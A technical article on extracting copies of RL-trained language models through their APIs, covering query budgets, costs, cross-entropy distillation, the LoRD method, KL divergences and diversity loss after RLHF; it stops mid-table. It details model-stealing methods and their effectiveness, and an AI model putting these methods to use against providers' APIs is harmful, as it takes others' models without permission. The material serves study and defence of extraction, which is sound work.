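# Model extraction of language models trained by reinforcement learning: cross-entropy distillation, reinforcement-learning methods and defences

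## What copying a language model through its API means

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers it returns to queries. A company that spends heavily on training a model usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send an input and receive an output. The customer never sees the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. But a customer who stores enough inputs and outputs can use them to train a second model that responds much like the first. Papers call the model behind the API the victim, the teacher or the target, and the copy the surrogate, the local model or the student.

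Extraction uses the methods of knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, usually with full access to both. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) describes two differences between extraction and ordinary distillation. The copier does not know what data the target was trained on, so the queries typically fall outside the target's training distribution. Most APIs also withhold the output probabilities that ordinary distillation uses.

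### The four stages

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides extraction into acquiring queries, interacting with the target, training the student and evaluating it. For example, someone might want a small model that solves arithmetic word problems as well as a commercial one does.

The copier first collects prompts, and does not need to know the answers. For example, a prompt might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and travels for 85 minutes. The number of prompts the copier sends is called the query budget. Liu and colleagues mostly used a budget of 1,000 prompts, taken from a pool of 100,000. Four fifths of the pool were general user instructions, and the rest were questions from public datasets in mathematics, science and common sense.

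Next, the copier sends each prompt to the target and stores the reply, here "It arrives at 11:05." A budget of B queries yields B prompt-reply pairs, which make up the whole training set.

The copier then takes a model whose parameters they can change, normally one that has already learned to write by training on a large body of text, and adjusts it until it tends to produce the stored answers. Liu and colleagues compared extraction methods using two open-weight models from Meta, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (70 billion parameters) as the target and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion) as the student.

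Finally, the copier tests the student on prompts that were not used in training, checking both whether its answers match the target's and whether they are correct. These two measures can disagree. If the target wrongly gives an arrival time of 10:65 and the student does too, the student has copied the target perfectly on that question but answered it incorrectly.

### Recovering parameters, matching behaviour, gaining ability

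Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, built their account of extraction around this disagreement. They define accuracy as the probability that the copy gives the correct label on the underlying task, and fidelity as the probability that the copy and the target give the same label, right or wrong. Which one matters, they argue, depends on the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a free substitute for the service cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the target's mistakes. Someone who wants to test a later attack on the copy before using it on the target needs the copy to reproduce those mistakes too.

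For language models the corresponding terms are capability, meaning how well the student solves tasks, and fidelity, meaning how closely its answers resemble the target's. Liu and colleagues measure capability as average accuracy over six public tests. They measure fidelity by comparing the student's and the target's replies to the same 3,000 prompts with BERTScore, which uses another language model to score the similarity of two texts. Two of the methods they tested had almost the same capability, at 61.05% and 61.10%, but scored 0.073 and 0.337 on fidelity. The method with the lower fidelity trained its student only on answers parsed out of the target's replies, which probably explains the gap, since the student learned what to answer but little of how the target writes.

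Recovering the parameters themselves is a more ambitious aim, and for simple models it is surprisingly easy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, brought extraction to the commercial prediction services of the time. One of their targets was logistic regression, which takes an input **x** of d numbers and returns the confidence

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}$$

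where the d weights **w** and the offset β are secret. Taking the logarithm of p/(1−p) gives **w**·**x** + β, so each query supplies one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, with models of their own standing in for a customer's, Tramèr and colleagues obtained a copy that matched the target on every tested input after 650 queries and 70 seconds.

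Jagielski and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the exact weights of a typical neural network from its answers alone, because many different sets of weights produce identical answers. For example, multiplying everything that enters a neuron by a positive number c and dividing everything that leaves it by c changes no output. At best, queries can yield a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the target on every input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for two-layer networks, given very precise numerical outputs, and proved that some networks require a number of queries that grows exponentially with their width. Training a copy on the target's answers is a far more general method, but it tends to fall short of equivalence. In an experiment cited in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), a copier who had the complete training data and all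 the training settings reached a fidelity of only 93.4%.

The methods that Liu and colleagues compare try to reproduce the target model's behaviour rather than recover its parameters. This is what extraction usually means for large language models, although an attacker can still recover some parameters from an API that returns detailed numerical outputs.

### Copying language systems before ChatGPT

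Before chatbots became commercial products, researchers had shown that a language system could be copied from its answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, studied classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT, Google's publicly released language model. Their copies also started from BERT, and this pretrained starting point made extraction easier. The queries did not have to be meaningful sentences. On a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, the target scored 93.1%, a copy trained on the target's answers to random strings of words scored 90.1%, and a copy trained on its answers to Wikipedia sentences scored 91.4%. The queries for each of these copies would have cost about 62 dollars at the time, and the most expensive extraction in the paper would have cost about 500 dollars.

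These copies performed the task better than they reproduced the target's answers. On reading comprehension, a copy made with Wikipedia queries scored 86.1 on the benchmark's own questions, against the target's 90.6. Krishna and colleagues also compared the two models on new queries like those used to train the copy, in which the questions made little sense, and found agreement of only 59.2.

Wallace and colleagues moved from copying labels to copying whole sentences. They sent English text to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a copy of each on the German translations. On BLEU, a 0 to 100 score for overlap with a human translation, Bing reached 32.9 and its copy 32.4; all three copies came within 0.6 points of the originals. They queried about 4.5 million sentences, which they estimated could cost as little as 10 dollars. The copies also had high fidelity. In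 a simulated version of the experiment, a copy scored close to 70 BLEU against its target, while two translation models trained on the same data with different random seeds scored 62.1 against each other.

### What the copier sees, and what the copier can afford

Some APIs give text-only access, returning just the generated text. Others also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of text it chose and sometimes to a few alternatives. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, call the first kind of access black-box and the second grey-box. When they ran their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo was the only commercial model in their study that returned logprobs, for at most five candidates at each position.

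How much confidence values help a copier depends on the copier's aim. The equations of Tramèr and colleagues require them, and for some types of model their alternative methods needed up to 100 times as many queries. A copier who trains by imitation loses much less without them. When Krishna and colleagues repeated three of their extractions with labels alone instead of probabilities, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time.

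The student is nearly always much smaller than the target. Liang and colleagues' student, Llama3-8B, has about 4.5% as many parameters as GPT-3.5-turbo, which they take to have 175 billion. They assume that the copier has fewer queries and less hardware than the owner had, because someone who could train and run a model of the target's size would have much less reason to copy one. Earlier work on extraction had often assumed that a copy must be at least as large as the original to hold the same knowledge. On a narrow task, size also matters less than one might expect. When Liang and colleagues varied the student from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, German-to-English translation improved steadily with size, but on Russian-to-English even the largest student did worse than a student with 1.3 billion parameters did on German-to-English. They suggest that a student needs some grounding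 in the task, such as exposure to Russian text, before it can learn much from the target's answers.

A small student cannot reproduce everything about a large target, so the training objective has to settle which discrepancies count most.

### Cross-entropy, SeqKD and two directions of error

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens written so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

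Cross-entropy training makes the stored answers probable. For a student with parameters θ, the loss over prompts i and token positions j is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log P_\theta\left(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<j}\right)$$

where $y_{i,<j}$ stands for the tokens of the stored answer that come before position j. Suppose that the answer "11:05" consists of three tokens and that the untrained student gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.95 and 0.2. The product is 0.076 and the loss is 2.58. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.8, the loss drops to 0.34. Statisticians know the same procedure as maximum-likelihood estimation, and machine-learning papers often call it supervised fine-tuning. At every position the student predicts the next token of an answer that the target wrote; it never has to continue from its own words.

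Training a model on another model's answers is called sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced in 2016. It became the standard way to copy a model through an API because it needs only text.

What SeqKD aims at is easiest to see through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions that equals zero only when they are identical. It gives different values depending on whose answers one averages over. With $P_T$ for the target and $P_S$ for the student:

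$$\text{forward: } \sum_y P_T(y|x)\log\frac{P_T(y|x)}{P_S(y|x)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y P_S(y|x)\log\frac{P_S(y|x)}{P_T(y|x)}$$

The forward divergence is large when the student gives little probability to something the target often writes. The reverse divergence is large when the student often writes something that the target would almost never write. Take an invented prompt with two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C, and two students that are both too limited to match the target:

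| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The broad student is the better copy by forward divergence, even though it gives the bad answer 40% of the time. By reverse divergence the narrow student is better, although it almost never gives one of the good answers.

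Averaged over answers sampled from the target, the cross-entropy loss equals the forward divergence plus a constant that the student cannot affect, so lowering one lowers the other. This holds only if the answers are sampled from the target's distribution. Liu and colleagues had their target pick the most probable token at every step, and a student trained on such answers learns only the reply this produces, not how the target's answers vary. The reverse divergence is harder to minimise through an API, because computing it requires the target's probability for text that the student wrote, which text-only access does not reveal.

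### Where reinforcement learning comes in

The targets of Krishna and colleagues had learned their tasks from labelled examples, as had the translation models that Wallace and colleagues built for their simulations. Copying them by cross-entropy therefore meant repeating, with the target's answers as labels, much the same kind of training that had produced them. Today's commercial chat models go through a further stage. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training adjusts its parameters to maximise

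$$R(x,\hat{y}) - \beta\, D_{KL}\left[P_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_{init}(\cdot|x)\right]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is an answer that the model has just generated, R is the reward model's score, and $P_{init}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and β sets its strength. Without it the model could wander into strange text that happens to score well.

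Liang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy distillation is mismatched to targets trained with RLHF. RLHF moves probability from worse answers to better ones among those the model itself produces, while cross-entropy raises the probability of one fixed answer and places no direct constraint on the alternatives. They attribute the poor performance of earlier extraction methods on large language models to this mismatch, and in their own method, LoRD, the student learns from a ranking of its own answers. This explanation is open to doubt because the copier receives text, which doesn't show how the target was trained. If two targets gave every answer with the same probability, one after RLHF and the other after supervised training alone, no sequence of queries could distinguish them, and the same training method would copy both equally well. So if reinforcement learning makes a target harder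 to copy with cross-entropy, it must do so by changing the answers in some way that a small student with a limited query budget handles badly.

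## What reinforcement learning does to a model's answers, and what cross-entropy learns from them

The RLHF objective rewards high-scoring answers and penalises drift from the starting model. For a single prompt, it has an exact solution, which shows how training changes the answers a copier receives.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

Fix a prompt, and write $P_{init}(y)$ for the starting model's probability of answer y and R(y) for that answer's reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and Liang and colleagues in the appendix to their LoRD paper, both derive the distribution that maximises the objective:

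$$P^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{init}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} P_{init}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The trained model's probability of an answer is proportional to the starting probability times an exponential in the reward, and Z just makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $R(y) = \beta\log P^*(y) + \beta\log Z - \beta\log P_{init}(y)$. Putting this into the objective for any candidate distribution P cancels the terms in $P_{init}$ and leaves

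$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\left[P\,\|\,P^*\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on P, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when P equals P*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5 the exponential factors are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors and rescaling gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, so the least likely answer becomes the most likely. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.76, and subtracting the penalty of 0.46 leaves 1.31. A model that always gave the third answer would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.80, which leaves only 1.20.

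The outcome depends heavily on β, as the same three answers show:

| | Answer 1 (reward 0) | Answer 2 (reward 1) | Answer 3 (reward 2) | Chance that ten samples miss answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 2% |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 14% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 69% |
| β = 0.1 | <0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | >99.9% |

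At β = 0.5, the target still gives the first answer about once in 27 replies, but a copier who sends the prompt ten times will probably not see it.

Without the penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty prevents complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective has a single maximum, at which every answer the starting model could give keeps a non-zero probability. That probability can be tiny, as in the last row of the table, where the first answer keeps about five in a billion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pull towards a single outcome comes from maximising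 expected reward and that the penalty only opposes it, so developers have to tune β carefully.

The formula also applies beyond human feedback. Developers of reasoning models often use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum has the right answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the penalised objective and its optimum are the same in both cases, and only the source of the reward differs. It also notes that common algorithms optimise approximations of this objective. The formula therefore describes what training aims for, and a real model may stop well short of it or end up somewhere else.

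### How much narrower the answers become

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much the variety of a model's answers narrowed at each stage of training. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 prompts they drew 16 answers and scored how much the answers varied in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted one another. RLHF produced substantially less varied answers to a given prompt than supervised fine-tuning, the cross-entropy stage before it. When they instead scored a set containing one answer per prompt, the drop was smaller and appeared on only some of the measures. The RLHF models also performed better than the supervised ones, including on kinds of input not covered in training.

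Research on reasoning models has found a similar effect. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted how many different final answers a model produced as reinforcement learning went on. The number fell on average, and fell further on questions the model had not yet answered correctly. The formula doesn't predict a drop on those questions, because wrong answers all earn the same reward, and equal rewards leave the starting probabilities unchanged. But the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them, and the paper attributes the effect to habits learned on solved questions spreading to unsolved ones. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of convergence in the reasoning itself to detect which problems developers trained a model on.

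Reinforcement learning is not always the main cause, though. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They compared three families of 7-billion-parameter models that all began from the same base model:

- The Think models went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
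- The Instruct models went through the same three kinds of training, but their supervised stage started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and used data from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a model that turns each text into a vector. They report each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

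| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their diversity during the supervised stage, which was cross-entropy distillation from two teachers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to maximum-likelihood training on a narrow set of answers. In their account, the two teachers wrote in similar ways, and the student reproduced the narrow mixture. Their evidence is a comparison between existing models that differed in data, starting checkpoint and answer format, so it can't fully separate these causes. It is consistent with an earlier paper, though. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that cross-entropy fine-tuning significantly reduced the variety of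 a pretrained model's answers without any reinforcement learning.

The RL-Zero result is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the formula. Its developers used no KL penalty, so in theory training should have collapsed the model onto its highest-reward answers. But it kept 93% of its diversity, presumably because training stopped long before reaching that optimum. The RL-Zero models were also much less accurate, solving between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on a single attempt, against 93% for Think.

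Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, between 57% and 64% of the drop in variety on mathematics remained, so the rest came from fewer wrong answers. Losing those errors doesn't hurt a copier who wants the target's capability, but one who wants fidelity has to match whatever distribution the target has, including its remaining errors.

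The apparent size of the loss also depends on how diversity is measured. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a case study of RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, found the same fall in three measures of diversity, which covered wording, meaning and how predictable further answers become after reading earlier ones. On story writing, however, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

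Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were, and compared the ratings with the standard measure of similarity in meaning, the similarity between whole-answer vectors. This measure had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, against 0.606 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Its correlation with the ratings for form, such as the use of lists and headings, was only 0.140. So two answers can score as almost identical on this measure and still seem quite different to a reader.

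Qiu and colleagues then compared successive releases from several model families between 2024 and 2026. On 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, a model's answers to the same prompt became more alike. Different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. Models differed most in their opening and closing phrases and their use of headings. Among 18 current models, two answers to the same prompt typically differed in length by 486 characters when they came from the same model and by 1,511 when they came from different ones. This makes fidelity easier to achieve when copying a target, because a handful of replies is enough to reveal habits that the target repeats and its competitors don't share.

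### The argument that cross-entropy is the wrong objective

In a paper presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Liang and colleagues base their case against cross-entropy on how each kind of training changes probabilities. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss at each position as a KL divergence from a "one-hot" distribution, which gives the observed token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. From this, they argue that cross-entropy leaves the alternatives "without explicit constraints".

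They reduce RLHF, in contrast, to a single goal, which is to raise

$$\log P(y^+|x) - \log P(y^-|x)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y^-$ the rejected one. LoRD ranks the student's own answers in pairs, so it raises a ratio of the same form. Their Proposition 1 says that LoRD's learning procedure is therefore consistent with RLHF, while cross-entropy is inconsistent with it. It says the same of knowledge distillation on the target's token probabilities, which tries to match every probability at once.

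Liang and colleagues expect the inconsistency to do harm when queries are scarce. A copier with a small query budget has perhaps one reply per prompt, and cross-entropy pushes the student towards giving exactly that reply. They argue that the student may memorise these replies without learning what makes them good, and then do badly on new prompts, which they call preference overfitting. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, one reply in five would not be the target's most likely answer, and a student that memorised its replies would learn each of those as the only right answer.

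Maximum-likelihood training assumes only that the stored answers are samples from the target's distribution, which is as true after RLHF as before it. Outside the paper, the claim sometimes appears in a stronger form that contradicts this. In *LoRD*, a short web summary, Liang (2026) writes that maximum-likelihood training "does not work well" on a target trained by reinforcement learning, because the training shifts the target's output distribution and "the MLE assumption no longer matches".

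### What cross-entropy learns from repeated answers

The one-hot description is accurate for a single reply, but a copier can collect many replies to the same prompt. If it sends the prompt from the example 1,000 times, the target will give the third answer about 801 times, the second about 163 times and the first about 37 times. The loss over these replies is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the observed frequencies. The student therefore learns to give the third answer about 22 times as often as the first, which is the ratio that RLHF created. It learns this ranking without training on ranked pairs, because the ranking is already present in how often each answer appears.

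Cross-entropy also constrains the alternatives more than the phrase "without explicit constraints" suggests. A model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each training step on a stored token raises that token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the student's current probability for it, so the alternatives with the highest probability fall the most. When another sample contains one of those alternatives, its score goes back up. Over many samples, these increases and decreases balance when the student's probabilities match the target's.

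The comparison with RLHF has a weakness on the other side as well. The formula for the optimum fixes the ratio between any two answers a and b:

$$\log\frac{P^*(a)}{P^*(b)} = \log\frac{P_{init}(a)}{P_{init}(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

This is a finite number. In the example, the third answer starts out 0.4 times as likely as the first and finishes 21.8 times as likely, where the penalty stops it. An objective that only raises the ratio has no stopping point, so a student that fully optimised it would drive the rejected answer's probability to zero. In their proof about LoRD, Liang and colleagues find that at zero loss the student gives the target's stored reply a probability of 1 and the rejected answer 0, though they note that training can't reach this limit. So Proposition 1 is right that LoRD and RLHF push probabilities in a similar direction, but following that direction as far as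 possible would not reproduce a target that gives varied answers.

Liang and colleagues accept that the choice of method doesn't matter in the ideal case. They state in Proposition 2 that, with enough samples, cross-entropy, knowledge distillation and LoRD all bring the student to the target's distribution. Their proof assumes that the loss falls to zero. For cross-entropy, that can happen only when the target always gives the same reply, because otherwise no student can predict every reply with certainty. In the example, the average loss can't go below 0.59, which is the entropy of the target's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. But the conclusion still holds for cross-entropy without that assumption. The average loss is the forward KL divergence plus this entropy, which doesn't depend on the student, so the loss is lowest exactly when the student's distribution matches the target's.

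Reinforcement learning can therefore make cross-entropy extraction harder in only a few ways. The copier may have too few samples, the student may be unable to represent the target's distribution, or the optimisation may stop before it reaches the best student available. If the student is limited, errors early in an answer can also throw off everything it writes afterwards. Too few samples and incomplete optimisation are also problems with targets that never went through reinforcement learning.

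Having few samples could even do less damage after RLHF. If the copier stores one reply to the example prompt, the chance that a second reply from the target would differ from it is 62% for the starting model and 33% after RLHF at β = 0.5. Because the trained target repeats itself more, a single reply is a better guide to what it usually does, and a student that memorises the reply makes a smaller mistake. The copier loses the rare answers, which matters if the copy has to reproduce unusual behaviour, for example to study the target's failures, but matters much less if the student only has to solve the same tasks.

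Memorising is also less likely than the example makes it seem, because a student learns from many prompts. If a thousand prompts offer the same kind of choice, such as whether to answer briefly or show the working, one reply to each still shows how often the target uses each style. A student that can't store every reply separately has to learn these proportions, but one that can may still memorise the replies. This is ordinary overfitting, and the usual remedies are to stop training earlier or test on prompts held back from training.

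### Counting possible texts

Liang and colleagues also make a mathematical argument that LoRD needs fewer queries. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $N_Q$ the length of a prompt and $N_R$ the length of a reply. They state that the ideal number of queries for cross-entropy is of the order of

$$V^{N_Q}\cdot V^{N_R}$$

because that many queries would fill the whole space of prompts and replies. LoRD's student generates its own candidate replies, so they replace the second factor with a constant C that depends on the student's ability, giving $V^{N_Q}\cdot C$.

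These expressions give the number of possible texts, not the number of samples a student needs to reach a given accuracy, as a bound on learning would. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and prompts and replies of only ten tokens each, the figure is about 10<sup>94</sup> for cross-entropy and about 10<sup>47</sup> times C for LoRD. Both are far too large for anyone to collect that many samples. Yet in their main experiments Liang and colleagues used fewer than 100 queries, and both methods produced students that were much better than the untrained model.

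The reason is that a copier doesn't have to see every possible reply. Take a reply that the target gives with probability p. After n queries with the same prompt, the typical error in its observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

For the most common answer in the example, with p = 0.80, this comes to about 13 percentage points after ten queries and 4 points after a hundred. It doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the reply. Replies that the target almost never gives remain unseen, but they contribute little to its normal behaviour. Generalising from the training prompts to new ones is harder, and there both expressions contain the same factor, $V^{N_Q}$. So even if the argument is correct, it gives LoRD no advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

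A weaker version of the claim is plausible. The student can generate and rank its own candidates without further queries to the target, which gives it more training signal from each reply the copier has paid for. But the candidates contain no new information about the target, since the student wrote them. They help only if the student already knows enough that the candidates close to the target's reply are also answers the target would rate highly. Experiments have to show how often this assumption holds.

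### What the probability measurements show

Liang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the target, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the Llama3-8B students gave to candidate tokens as they wrote. The comparison covers only the most likely tokens, at most five per position. Their table gives the entropy of each student's distribution, its KL divergence from the target's, and a rank correlation, which equals 1 when student and target rank the candidate tokens identically.

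| | Entropy | KL divergence from target | Rank correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training prompts** | | | |
| Untrained student | 0.395 | 0.503 | 0.620 |
| LoRD | 0.209 | 0.051 | 0.880 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.271 | 0.029 | 0.780 |
| **Test prompts** | | | |
| Untrained student | 0.269 | 0.471 | 0.680 |
| LoRD | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.640 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.275 | 0.032 | 0.274 |

LoRD and cross-entropy copied the target about equally well on new prompts, with KL divergences of 0.033 and 0.032. The cross-entropy student's divergence was only slightly lower on its training prompts, at 0.029, whereas serious overfitting should have produced a much larger gap.

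On test prompts, the rank correlation was 0.640 for LoRD, 0.274 for cross-entropy and 0.680 for the untrained student. LoRD therefore seems to have preserved an ordering that the student already had, while cross-entropy disturbed it. Cross-entropy had scored 0.780 on the training prompts, and Liang and colleagues take the drop as evidence that it can't imitate the target's predictions beyond its training data.

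It is also unclear how much the ordering matters. With five candidates, swapping the two least likely tokens lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9, and so does swapping the two most likely. When two students have the same KL divergence but very different rank correlations, the difference probably lies among tokens that the models rarely choose. That difference would hardly matter to a copier who wants a capable student, but it could matter to one who needs high fidelity on unusual outputs.

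Liang and colleagues write that the cross-entropy student's distributions are "consistently sharper" than LoRD's, and offer this as support for their account of preference overfitting. A sharper distribution has lower entropy, because it concentrates more probability on a few tokens. But in their table the LoRD student has the lower entropy on both sets of prompts, at 0.122 against 0.275 on the test prompts. For a choice between two tokens, and assuming natural logarithms, those values mean that the more likely token has a probability of about 97% for LoRD and 92% for cross-entropy. Either the description or the numbers must be wrong, and if the numbers are right, LoRD produced the more concentrated student. The table doesn't include the target's entropy, so we can't tell which student was closer to the target's sharpness.

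Another entry in the table raises doubts about the measurements. On the test prompts, Liang and colleagues report a KL divergence of only 0.001 between the cross-entropy student and the untrained model it started from, and nearly equal entropies of 0.275 and 0.269. These figures suggest that the student hardly changed, which is difficult to reconcile with the report that it closed 93% of the untrained model's distance from the target. The table gives no error ranges, and the measurements are too unreliable to be strong evidence about either method.

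An experiment could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by copying the same target from just before and just after that stage of training, with the same student, prompts and query budget. If Liang and colleagues are right, cross-entropy should fall further behind LoRD on the later version. Their own experiments can't test this, because they chose only targets that had gone through alignment training such as RLHF. The Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues studied would make the comparison possible. But in the Think family, the reinforcement-learning stage hardly changed the diversity of the answers, so a useful test would also need a model like Instruct, whose answers became noticeably less diverse during preference training.

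## Why a student trained on copied answers can fail when it writes its own

Cross-entropy distillation has two weaknesses that don't depend on how the developer trained the target. First, a student too small to match the target has to get some probabilities wrong, and minimising cross-entropy can produce a student that often gives bad answers. Second, a student trained only on the target's text may make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

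### What a small student gives up

Forward and reverse KL can disagree about which of two limited students is the better copy, and a second example shows what the disagreement costs a copier. Suppose the target gives each of two good answers 48% of the time and a bad answer 4% of the time. The student can't represent this distribution, and the closest it can come is one of two compromises:

| | Good answer 1 | Bad answer | Good answer 2 | Average cross-entropy loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
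|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Cross-entropy training favours student A, which gives the bad answer 34% of the time. The target rarely gives that answer, so the probability student A puts on it adds almost nothing to the loss directly. It raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the good answers. Student B gives the second good answer just 8% of the time, while the target gives it in nearly half its replies. This shortfall accounts for 1.21 of student B's loss of 1.42.

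Under the reverse divergence, the bad answer adds 0.73 to student A's total, and student B has the lower divergence. A copier who wants capability should also prefer student B, which gives a good answer 98% of the time, compared with 66% for student A. Neither student has high fidelity.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that a large model has many more kinds of likely reply to an open-ended prompt than a small student can express. A student that tries to cover them all puts probability on text in between, which the target would almost never write. The paper illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. Minimising the forward divergence produces a wide curve that covers the gap between the peaks, while minimising the reverse divergence produces a narrow curve over one of them. In the paper's experiments, the two divergences worked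 about equally well on prompts whose reference answer was at most five tokens long, where there are few possible replies to cover. The reverse divergence worked better when the reference answer was longer.

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains that the two objectives are equivalent in theory if the student has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum. These conditions rarely hold for language models, so the choice of divergence matters. The paper adds that a drawback of the reverse divergence is that it can stay low even when the student matches the target poorly on the tokens other than the main one at each position.

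Reinforcement learning may make the compromise easier, because it can concentrate the target's probability on a few answers. If it had moved the target in the example to 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, student B would match the target exactly and have the lowest cross-entropy.

### How one mistake leads to more

A student trained by cross-entropy learns to continue the teacher's words, but when it answers a prompt alone it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. For example, when asked about the train that leaves at 9:40 and travels for 85 minutes, it might write that 85 minutes is 1 hour and 15 minutes. That sentence probably appears in none of the stored replies, so training gave the student no example of what to write next, and it may carry on to an arrival time of 10:55.

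Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for systems that learn a task, such as driving, by copying an expert's actions. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would meet. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, it would make about εT of them over T steps. But a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, and from there the learner may get every later step wrong. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with εT².

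For a student that makes a mistake on one token in a thousand and never recovers, the difference is large:

| Length of reply | Expected wrong tokens if mistakes are independent | Expected wrong tokens if the student never recovers |
|---|---|---|
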